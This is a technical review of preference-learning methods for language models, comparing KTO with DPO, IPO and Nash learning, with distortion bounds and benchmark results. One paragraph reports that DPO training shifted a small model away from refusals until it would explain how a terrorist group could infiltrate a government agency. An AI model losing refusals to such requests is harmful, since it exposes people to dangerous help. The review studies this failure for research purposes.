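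The argument holds for a person with an outside reference point, such as the advice a good friend would give. Such a person may find both replies poor and still prefer the warm one. Something similar holds for KTO in practice, because all the prompts in a microbatch share one reference point. With eight prompts, lowering the rewards for one of them by 3 lowers the average by only 0.375. Shifting the implied rewards of every answer to one prompt by the same amount can therefore change KTO's loss, although the shift would cancel in DPO.

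That sensitivity helps only if the labels contain information about how much people valued the answers. Separate ratings of each answer do. Labels made by splitting a choice into one good and one bad answer don't, because someone who liked both answers and someone who hated both would produce the same labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with an automated one. But they trained on split choices, so KTO had no more of this information than DPO did. The theorem therefore supports collecting separate ratings more than it supports using KTO on choices.

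### When people contradict each other

Theorem 4.3 concerns a prompt with only two possible answers, $y_a$ and $y_b$. A majority $p$ of the recorded choices favour $y_a$ and the rest favour $y_b$. The average DPO loss is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad m = \beta\,[\log\rho(y_a) - \log\rho(y_b)]$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$. Solving for the model's probabilities gives

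$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a)}{\pi_\theta(y_b)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b)}$$

DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the majority's answer rather than the minority's by a fixed factor. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 55% majority, the factor is about 7.4. If the reference model was more than 7.4 times as likely to write the minority's answer, the perfectly trained DPO model is still more likely to write it. With a 60% majority, the factor is about 58.

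These thresholds are easy to reach when comparing exact wordings. One 100-token answer is about 7.4 times as likely as another if each of its tokens is 2% likelier on average. But a model rarely writes the same 100 tokens twice, so the theorem is more informative about kinds of answer, such as warm and blunt ones. Its worst case requires either a very narrow majority or a reference model with a strong bias, such as one that gives blunt advice 58 times as often as warm advice.

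The theorem compares where DPO ends up with the direction in which KTO moves. DPO moves in that direction too when it starts from the reference model, since it also makes the majority's answer relatively more likely. It is fairer to compare the two end points. With both weights at 1, the KTO loss for the prompt is

$$1 - (2p-1)\,\big[\sigma(u_a) - \sigma(u_b)\big]$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the scaled distances of the two answers from the reference point. If $p$ is above one half, the loss always falls as $y_a$ becomes more likely and $y_b$ less likely. Since each training step treats the reference point as fixed, there is no balance at which the push stops, and the optimum puts all the probability on the majority's answer. The size of the majority affects only the speed. A 55% majority pushes a tenth as hard as a unanimous one, so a short training run may end well before the model reaches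 certainty.

KTO thus avoids DPO's worst case, but it can ignore what a minority wants. If 45% of people want blunt advice, a fully trained KTO model never gives it to them, while DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that favors neither style gives it about 12% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that it could make people's preferences more alike if many of them use KTO-trained models. Whether siding with the majority serves people well on average also depends on how strongly each side feels.

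The result depends on equal weights. Developers often adjust these weights for other reasons, and a small change can restore variety. Suppose $\lambda_D = 1.5$ and $\lambda_U = 1$, which is within the recommended range when good and bad labels are equally common. With a 55% majority, the good labels on the minority's answer now outweigh its bad ones, so KTO pushes both answers up, but it pushes the majority's three times as hard. With only two possible answers and $\beta = 0.1$, training converges to a model that writes the majority's answer roughly 75% of the time.

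Ethayarajh and colleagues present the theorem as evidence about intransitive feedback, but a cycle of preferences needs at least three answers. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A once each, every answer gets one good label and one bad one, and their effects cancel in KTO. DPO's loss is lowest when all three implied rewards are equal. Neither method moves the model away from the reference model, so KTO has no advantage in this simple case.

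Based on these results, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better when the preference data has little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit. They recommend KTO when the data is noisy and contradictory. They don't say how much noise is enough to favour KTO, but they think most public datasets have it, since these pool the judgements of many people who probably disagree.

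### Why clean preferences can be a problem too

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, find a weakness in DPO when preferences are unanimous. If everyone prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$, the Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite gap between their rewards. The drift penalty is finite and cannot offset this gap, so the ideal DPO model never writes $y_b$, however large $\beta$ is.

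Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples often make them look so. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three random judges will all pick it about half the time. If only one judge rates each pair, every recorded preference looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less from this because in practice its reward model never fits the data well enough to produce infinite rewards. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, a 2024 paper on training with newly generated answers, likewise describes the reward model as an important restraint that DPO removes.

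The trouble comes from the way the Bradley-Terry model turns probabilities into rewards. Raising the chance that people prefer an answer from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its reward, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose to maximise the probability itself, which can't exceed one:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

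Here $\mu$ is the source of the answers that people compared. The method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), needs no reward model either. Its loss on recorded choices is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO's loss always falls as the margin grows, but IPO's rises again once the margin passes the target of $1/(2\beta)$. When people disagree about two answers and a fraction $p$ prefer the first, the opposing targets partly cancel, and IPO's loss is lowest when the margin in favour of the first answer is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. The table gives the factor by which each method, fully trained with $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights in KTO, multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the majority's answer.

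| Share preferring the answer | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.6 | No limit |
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 | No limit |
| 70% | 4,800 | 7.4 | No limit |
| 100% | No limit | 148 | No limit |

$\beta$ has a different meaning in each method, so the pattern within each column is more informative than the differences between columns. DPO's constraint on the policy weakens as agreement grows. KTO has no such constraint for a majority of any size, so the objection to DPO applies even more strongly to KTO, although KTO's shrinking gradients slow its updates.

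IPO's restraint can also leave the rejected answer ranked first. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this can happen even when the IPO loss is zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, it happens if the reference model was more than 148 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one. At the same $\beta$, a 55% majority changes the odds by a factor of only 1.6 under IPO, so IPO is more exposed than DPO to the problem in Theorem 4.3.

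Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested their argument on toy problems with three or four abstract options. When one option won all its comparisons, DPO learned to choose it every time at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. These results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how much the problem matters in a language model trained for only one or a few passes over the data.

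### Win rate as the target

IPO's original objective maximises a win rate against the source of the training answers. The proof by Zhang and Ranganath mentioned earlier singles out win rate as the measure to use, given two conditions. When each of two models always gives a single answer, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the first model's answer. When a model mixes two ways of answering, its score must be the average of their separate scores, weighted by how often the model uses each.

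DPO's loss doesn't track win rate, because it averages over recorded pairs, however rarely the trained model would write those answers. The same is true of KTO's loss and of IPO's loss on recorded choices, even though IPO's comes from a win-rate objective. But with a fixed reference point $z_0$, KTO's value, $\sigma(\beta[\log\rho(y) - z_0])$, has the same form as the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer beats another at the reference point. A version of KTO that averaged this value over the model's own answers would be close to maximising a win rate against a typical answer, so the gap between utility and preference depends partly on which answers a method averages over.

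Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the model that maximises win rate against one opponent also maximises it against every other. When preferences form cycles, the best model depends on the opponent. One solution is to let the opponent improve too. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, a 2025 paper that extends IPO, cites a proof that minimising IPO's loss on freshly generated answers is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium. If we ignore the drift penalty, the equilibrium is a model that no other model beats more than half the time.

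These arguments haven't clearly settled which objective works better in practice. Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that optimise win rate directly did worse than their theory would suggest, because it is hard to train models with them. Optimisation success predicted a model's performance better than the choice among win-rate objectives did. For DPO, they recommend using win rate to choose among versions of the model saved during training.

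Their proof also assumes that comparisons are the only evidence of what people want. If people rated each answer separately, a developer could average those ratings instead, and the proof gives no reason to prefer win rate over the average rating.

### When training makes preferred answers less likely

DPO tends to make both answers in a pair less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) partly explain this in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the DPO loss solves both the RLHF problem, whose drift penalty covers every possible answer, and a different problem, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, usually two per prompt.

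Each answer contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\rho(y)\log\rho(y)$ to the penalty. This is lowest, and negative, when $\rho(y) = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The penalty can't be negative when summed over all answers, but it can be when summed over only two, so making both less likely reduces it. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those in it, every optimal model for the narrower problem gives the recorded answers, including the preferred ones, at most 37% of their original probability. Such an answer is likely to exist when the dataset has only two of countless possible answers. The loss therefore allows DPO training to end there, but this doesn't prove that it always does.

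Pipano and colleagues designed a loss, SquaredPO, that replaces $\log\rho(y)$ in DPO with $\log\rho(y)/\rho(y)$. This makes the effective $\beta$ rise as an answer becomes less likely, reaching 2.7 times its original value when the answer's probability has fallen to 37% of where it started. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on Reddit summaries. SquaredPO reduced displacement, but they describe its overall performance only as competitive with DPO's, so displacement may do limited harm in ordinary summaries.

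Displacement can do serious harm when the lost probability moves to dangerous answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Razin and colleagues with Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model. The model at first refused to explain how a terrorist group could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from refusals, and the model could then comply. Razin and colleagues linked displacement to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly, and found that removing such pairs could work better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

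Pairs can also interfere with each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 study of DPO's training data, reports that a single update on one pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. It also made answers similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely. When training used many pairs, updates on one pair affected others, which may be how a preferred answer ends up less likely.

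*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) adds a term that directly rewards the model for keeping preferred answers likely. The method did better than DPO on chat benchmarks with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. But it also limits how far the probabilities of words in rejected answers can fall, changes the margin and drops the reference model, so the benchmark gain alone doesn't show that DPO's main problem was making preferred answers less likely.

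KTO penalises a fall in a good answer's probability, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, the implied rewards of good and bad answers both fall under KTO too. Their Proposition 4.1 suggests why the model may not recover. The gradient that raises a good answer's probability is largest when the answer's implied reward is near the reference point, and almost zero once that reward has fallen far below it.

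## Whether comparisons can reveal what serves people on average

Even with unlimited data and perfect training, a model trained on people's choices can serve them badly, because a choice doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one answer. RLHF and DPO fit one set of rewards to everybody's pooled choices, as if a single person had made them all. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much utility users can lose this way when their preferences differ. They use "utility" to mean what an answer is worth to a user, not the output of KTO's formula.

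### A majority that hardly cares

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Most users find A slightly better, while the rest find A useless and B ideal.

| Users | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

Answer B is worth almost twice as much as answer A on average. But if everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the comparison data don't show that the people who chose A were almost indifferent.

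Training on these choices is worse than not training at all. A reference model that writes each answer half the time gives an average utility of 0.53. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the share of A to about 98%, which lowers the average to 0.37. KTO, trained on the same choices split into good and bad labels with equal weights, learns to always write A, which gives an average of 0.36. Siding with the majority lowers average utility here, though Ethayarajh and colleagues count it in KTO's favour. A win rate wouldn't reveal the problem, since a model that always writes A beats one that always writes B 60% of the time.

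### How to measure the loss

Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt with a fixed list of answers. Each user gives every answer a utility $u$ between 0 and 1, and the analysis assumes that these numbers mean the same for everyone. For each comparison, they draw a user at random and two answers from a distribution $\mu$. The user then picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(x) - u(y)]\big)$$

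So each user follows the Bradley-Terry model, but with their own utilities. The constant $\kappa$, or choice sharpness, sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. Gölz and colleagues write it as $\beta$ and call it a temperature, but this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the drift penalty. At $\kappa = 4.6$, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the second 1% of the time.

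A training method uses the comparisons to produce a model whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\tau$. If $U(\pi)$ is a model's average utility across users, the method's distortion is

$$\text{distortion} = \sup\ \frac{\max_{\pi:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\tau}\ U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{method}})}$$

The supremum is the worst case over all populations of users, reference models and limits $\tau$, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the utility they could have had. Developers usually penalise drift instead of capping it, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent.

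In the two-group example, A wins 59.6% of comparisons at a choice sharpness of 50, and a method that chooses A falls short of the best average by a factor of 1.94. At a sharpness of 4.6, A wins only 37%, because the nearly indifferent majority picks B in 39% of its comparisons. A wins more than half the comparisons only when the sharpness exceeds about 16, where a user would pick a worthless answer over an ideal one about once in ten million comparisons. Noise in people's choices is therefore useful, because people who care less choose less consistently.

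### Why some loss is unavoidable

Choice probabilities measure how much people care only imperfectly, because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in utility grows. At $\kappa = 4.6$, a lead of 0.1 in utility raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 61%, but a lead ten times as large raises it only to 99%. Ten users for whom the answer leads by 0.1 therefore add 113 percentage points in total, while one user for whom it leads by 1 adds 49, although the total lead in utility is the same. If the curve were a straight line, we could calculate the average difference in utility exactly from the share of wins.

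Gölz and colleagues build their worst case on this. A minority values one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the majority values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at some small amount. If that amount is 0.1 and $\kappa = 4.6$, a minority of about 19% exactly balances the majority, and both answers in any comparison are equally likely to win. The special answer has an average utility of 0.187 and each of the others has 0.081, but no number of comparisons can show which answer is special, and a guess from a long list is almost certainly wrong.

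As the majority's small amount approaches zero, the ratio between the two averages rises to

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

No method that gets one comparison from each user can guarantee lower distortion. With several comparisons per user, a method could in principle use patterns in each user's choices, but the same bound still holds for RLHF.

A developer can do better by assuming that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove in *The Sign Estimator* that the majority's choice in each pair then always matches the average ranking. The usual way of fitting rewards can still get that ranking wrong, because it gives less weight to people with strong, consistent preferences. Aouad and colleagues replace the usual loss with one that counts only whether the rewards put each pair in the right order. In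 a simulation with artificial personas based on real users, this cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It wouldn't help in the two-group example, where utilities aren't spread symmetrically and the majority chooses the answer that is worse on average.

### Nash Learning from Human Feedback

Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) drops the assumption that a single reward explains everybody's choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced the method and tested it on summarisation. Developers train a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts how likely a random annotator is to prefer the first. They then look for the language model that does best against its toughest opponent:

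$$\pi_{\text{NLHF}} = \arg\max_{\pi_1}\ \min_{\pi_2}\ \mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi_1,\;y_2\sim\pi_2}\big[P(y_1 \succ y_2)\big]$$

Both models must stay within the KL limit. Since they have the same options, the solution wins at least half the time on average against every permitted opponent. This solution is the Nash equilibrium mentioned earlier with IPO. In practice, the algorithm trains the model against a blend of itself and the initial model.

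Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, whatever the users, the reference model, the KL limit or the source of the comparisons. The proof is short. One permitted opponent is $\pi^*$, the model with the highest average utility, so NLHF wins at least half the time against it. Bounding the logistic curve with straight lines turns this win rate into a statement about utility:

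$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi_{\text{NLHF}} \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\left[\tfrac14\,U(\pi_{\text{NLHF}}) - \ell\,U(\pi^*)\right], \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12}{\kappa}$$

Rearranging shows that $U(\pi^*)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times $U(\pi_{\text{NLHF}})$, and $1/(4\ell)$ is exactly the bound from the coin-toss example.

RLHF does worse even without a limit on drift. It picks the answer with the highest share of wins against answers drawn from $\mu$, a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof for RLHF uses the straight-line bound twice, so its guarantee is the square of NLHF's. The true worst case may be better, but for sharp choices it is at least about $\kappa$, twice the minimum. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because both produce the same model when training is perfect.

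| Choice sharpness $\kappa$ | Chance of picking a worthless answer over an ideal one | Unavoidable distortion, matched by NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO without a drift limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |
| 50 | Practically zero | 25 | 625 |

NLHF's guarantee is weak when choices are very sharp. In the two-group example at a sharpness of 50, NLHF also selects A because A wins most comparisons.

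### When the model must stay near its starting point

With a limit on drift, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with choice sharpness. In an example of this, $\kappa = 10$ and there are three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. One user in a thousand values $b$ at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. The reference model splits its answers between $a$ and $b$ and almost never writes $c$, but $c$ appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as either $a$ or $b$.

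Almost every comparison involving $a$ or $b$ is therefore against $c$. Both nearly always lose, but $b$ wins about 10 times in 10,000 because a few people like it very much, while $a$ wins about 6 times, so RLHF gives $b$ the higher reward. The drift limit prevents the model from shifting to $c$, so it shifts to $b$, which gives an average utility of 0.001 instead of the 0.1 that $a$ would have given. In a direct comparison, $a$ beats $b$ 73% of the time, but such comparisons are too rare to affect the rewards much. NLHF would choose $a$ because it looks for an answer that wins against the alternatives the drift limit allows.

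Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited at any choice sharpness if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues including Haghtalab, is more favourable to RLHF. It attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and those the reference model writes. The paper studies a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards before training the language model. In a representative range of drift penalties, this version's distortion is roughly proportional to $\kappa B$, where $B$ is the largest logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities for an answer. With no mismatch, the distortion is proportional to $\kappa$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

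This favours collecting comparisons between answers that the reference model itself wrote. Datasets such as UltraFeedback don't meet that condition because they contain answers from many other models. The result also doesn't automatically extend to DPO, which has no separate reward model whose rewards a developer could clip.

Real losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They generated one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won unless the ratings tied. This makes choice sharpness infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee, but NLHF's average distortion in the worst-served of six overlapping groups was only 1.28. Serving a random coffee gave 1.12, so the test left little room for large losses, and NLHF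 left several groups worse off than a random choice did. Brodkey and colleagues didn't test RLHF or DPO.

Their own method lowered the figure to 1.08 by accounting for the groups each person belonged to, such as coffee experts or parents. Knowing the user would also help in the two-group example, where giving A to the 60% and B to the 40% yields an average of 0.76, better than giving everyone B.

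### Whether a thumbs-up carries the missing information

Gölz and colleagues describe a simpler kind of feedback that would avoid the loss. If people vote for an answer with probability equal to its utility, the share of votes is an unbiased estimate of average utility, an observation they take from a 2011 paper on voting by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia. Whether a thumbs-up works this way depends on when people give one.

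| When users approve of an answer | Approval of A | Approval of B |
|---|---|---|
| When they prefer it to the other answer | 60% | 40% |
| When it is worth more than 0.55 to them | 60% | 40% |
| With probability equal to its utility | 36% | 70% |

With a shared cut-off of 0.55, thumbs-up labels are no better than choices, because someone who values an answer at 0.6 counts as much as someone who values it at 1. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 would reverse the result, because 60% would approve of A and everyone would approve of B. If users' cut-offs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of a thumbs-up would equal the answer's utility. So differences in how strict people are, which look like noise, can make binary labels more informative.

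When KTO trains on these labels with equal weights for good and bad, it makes an answer more likely if more than half its labels are good. The size of the effect is proportional to the share of good labels minus the share of bad ones. With a cut-off of 0.55, this difference is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, so the model learns to give A. When approval follows utility, the difference is −0.28 for A and +0.40 for B, so the model learns to give B.

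Gölz and colleagues list KTO among the methods that don't account for disagreement between users, though they don't calculate its distortion. The unavoidable loss they describe applies to KTO when its labels come from splitting comparisons into chosen and rejected answers, if each user supplied one comparison. It doesn't apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels given to individual answers, which can contain information that comparisons lack. KTO's value curve can't supply that information, because it doesn't distinguish a delighted user from a mildly pleased one. Live user data is needed to show how closely users' approval follows what an answer is worth to them.

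### Asking people how much they care

Researchers can also ask people directly how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Economists call such information cardinal, while a choice or a ranking is ordinal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected over 25,000 judgements in which labellers said how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. The payments were hypothetical, and labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing.

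Whitfill and Slocum study priorities across prompts rather than disagreement between people. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of an unrelated answer. Each wins one comparison, so the record is the same whichever improvement matters more to the developer. They prove that no algorithm using only choices can always pick the better model.

Their method, cardinal DPO, uses IPO's squared loss but lets the stated payment $w$ for moving from $y$ to $y'$ set the target:

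$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = \sum\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y') - \log\rho(y)] - w\big)^2$$

When people disagree, this loss is lowest at their average payment. If payments matched utilities in the two-group example, the average for A over B would be $0.6 \times 0.1 - 0.4 \times 1 = -0.34$, which correctly favours B.

But Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This also removes any general difference in how much people care. If the 40% had strong feelings about every prompt and the 60% had weak ones, people in both groups would count about equally after rescaling, and A would win again.

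One test was small enough that labellers could say which of two models they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO picked the right model 90% of the time, and DPO 83%. Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the payment data. The two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often, but cardinal DPO led by 56.7% to 52.8% when larger payments counted for more. DPO was better where the answers differed mainly in style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. Cardinal DPO changes the loss as well as the data, so testing IPO on ordinary choices would have helped show how much of the gain came from the payments.

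Ratings and choices may work best together. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) modifies DPO so that a pair with a larger gap in ratings needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. The modified method beat DPO and IPO on average across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two chat benchmarks. It also beat a method that fits only the rating gaps, using the same squared loss as cardinal DPO. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings speed up learning and that some of this benefit remains when the ratings contain errors.

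Human ratings can be quite unreliable, though. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct choices for the same answers. The order implied by the ratings differed from the choice in 58% of 500 human comparisons. This overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because it includes cases where they rated two answers equally and then preferred one. Choices weren't very consistent either. An annotator's choice agreed with the consensus of three others only 62.7% of the time, while individual ratings differed from the consensus by an average of 1.08 points.

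Bansal and colleagues found that results also depend on whether evaluators rate answers or choose between them. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of several answers. When people judged the selected answers by choosing, the choice-trained reward model improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the choice-trained model's improvement was 4 points and the rating-trained model's was 5. A test based on choices may therefore favour models trained on choices, even if people would rate their answers no higher.

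## The first experiments comparing KTO with DPO

The first tests of KTO measured win rates, with GPT-4 choosing between answers. Ethayarajh announced the results in *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, a post for Contextual AI, which builds language models for businesses. The post is listed under December 7, 2023, in the company's research list, *Applied research for production AI*. Ethayarajh reported a big improvement over both SFT and DPO and invited businesses to order custom models. The company therefore had a commercial interest in the outcome, but it also released its code and 56 trained models for other researchers to study.

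Ethayarajh also wrote that KTO matched or exceeded DPO "without using preference data", but its labels came from preference datasets, with each preference pair split into a good answer and a bad one. *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the KTO paper, reported more mixed results than the announcement suggests.

### Seven models and three sets of feedback

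The main experiment used seven pretrained models. Four were Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three were Meta's original Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. All seven were trained on a mixture of three public datasets: Anthropic HH, in which people chose between two replies from an AI assistant; Stanford Human Preferences, in which preferences are inferred from votes on Reddit comments; and OpenAssistant, in which volunteers wrote and ranked replies.

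GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the ones the datasets would have supplied for SFT, which were generally those people had preferred.

Ethayarajh and colleagues first used this test to compare two human-aware losses (HALOs), DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two other losses, conditional SFT and SLiC. SLiC trains a model to favour the chosen answer by a set margin and adds an SFT term. The HALOs did at least as well as the other losses at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only for the two largest Llama models. Only these two models reached a 50% win rate, and only when trained with a HALO. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, training on feedback barely improved on SFT alone.

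The offline PPO gave every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1 instead of using a reward model. It still matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama. To keep training stable, Ethayarajh and colleagues never updated the reference model and let each token's probability range from a quarter to four times its original value before clipping took effect, whereas PPO usually allows only about 0.8 to 1.2 times. A crude score for each answer can evidently work about as well as fitting the probability of choices.

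This is weak evidence for HALOs as a family. The experiments compared only two losses on each side, and these differed in many ways besides whether they met the definition. Ethayarajh and colleagues also simplified SLiC by using the SFT data instead of answers sampled from the reference model, because sampling was slow.

How KTO compared with DPO depended on whether SFT came first. After SFT, the two methods had similar win rates at all model sizes. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters (p < 0.01), even after correcting for multiple comparisons. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

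Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity before KTO's advantage appears. But the largest Pythia model has more parameters than the smallest Llama model, so size alone can't explain the pattern.

### What DPO does without supervised fine-tuning

When DPO training started directly from a pretrained model, the answers became much longer, and the models rambled and invented whole conversations. KTO kept the average length roughly the same. With the two larger Llama models, KTO alone did about as well as SFT followed by KTO. None of the other methods in the experiment did as well without SFT as with it.

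One likely reason is that a pretrained model hasn't learned where an answer should stop. DPO's loss can fall even when both answers become less likely. KTO instead rewards the model for making good answers more likely, including their endings, so it teaches some of what the model would otherwise learn from SFT.

In another test that supports this, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a model with KTO on good examples alone, the same data SFT would use. With $\beta = 0.01$, its average score over six benchmarks was 29.6, compared with 29.7 for SFT. It did slightly worse on open-ended instructions, where it won 5.3% of comparisons and SFT won 7.2%.

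KTO's significant wins on the Llama models may therefore be better evidence that it can replace SFT than that it learns preferences better. A judge can easily reject an answer that continues into an imaginary conversation. Developers normally do SFT first, so the tie after SFT is more relevant to them.

SFT didn't always fix the problem, however. In one example, a user asks the 30-billion-parameter Llama for shows like *Breaking Bad*. The SFT model replies that many shows have similar elements but doesn't name any. After SFT and KTO, the model suggests *Narcos*, *Sons of Anarchy* and *Better Call Saul*. After SFT and DPO, it makes suggestions, then invents several more questions from the user and answers them. Ethayarajh and colleagues had to cut the answer short to print it. A single example doesn't show how often this happened.

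### The UltraFeedback run

KTO had a clearer lead in an experiment that did start from an SFT model. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the SFT version of Zephyr, a chat model based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback. They measured open-ended answers with AlpacaEval 2, using GPT-4 Turbo to compare the model's answers to 805 instructions with answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written. The other five benchmarks have answer keys or automatic tests.

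| Benchmark | Task | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Open-ended instructions | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| TydiQA | Short answers in several languages | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 |
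| Average | | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 |

The average isn't a good guide to open-ended writing, because mathematics and reasoning account for 3.7 points of KTO's 3.8-point lead. AlpacaEval 2 adds 0.8 points, and TydiQA subtracts 0.9.

On AlpacaEval 2, KTO beat DPO by 4.7 points. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 10% has a standard error of about one point, so the choice of instructions is unlikely to explain a gap this large. But this standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, and each method was run only once. The win rates also aren't corrected for answer length.

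This experiment also used no human feedback, since GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings and a related model judged the results. It shows that KTO learned more than DPO from one language model's judgements, but not that people valued KTO's answers more.

KTO's loss of 5.3 points on TydiQA is harder to interpret. The benchmark scores answers by their word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply can score badly. However, a version of KTO trained on half the answers scored 37.7, slightly above DPO, so the standard version's low score may be an accident of that run.

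### Which part of KTO helps

Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed KTO one part at a time and repeated the UltraFeedback training.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 12.5 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 12.1 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 |
| One answer per prompt | 11.6 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 |
| Straight line for the value curve | 10.3 | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 |
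| No reference model | 9.7 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 |
| DPO's value curve | 7.4 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 |
| DPO itself | 7.8 | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 |

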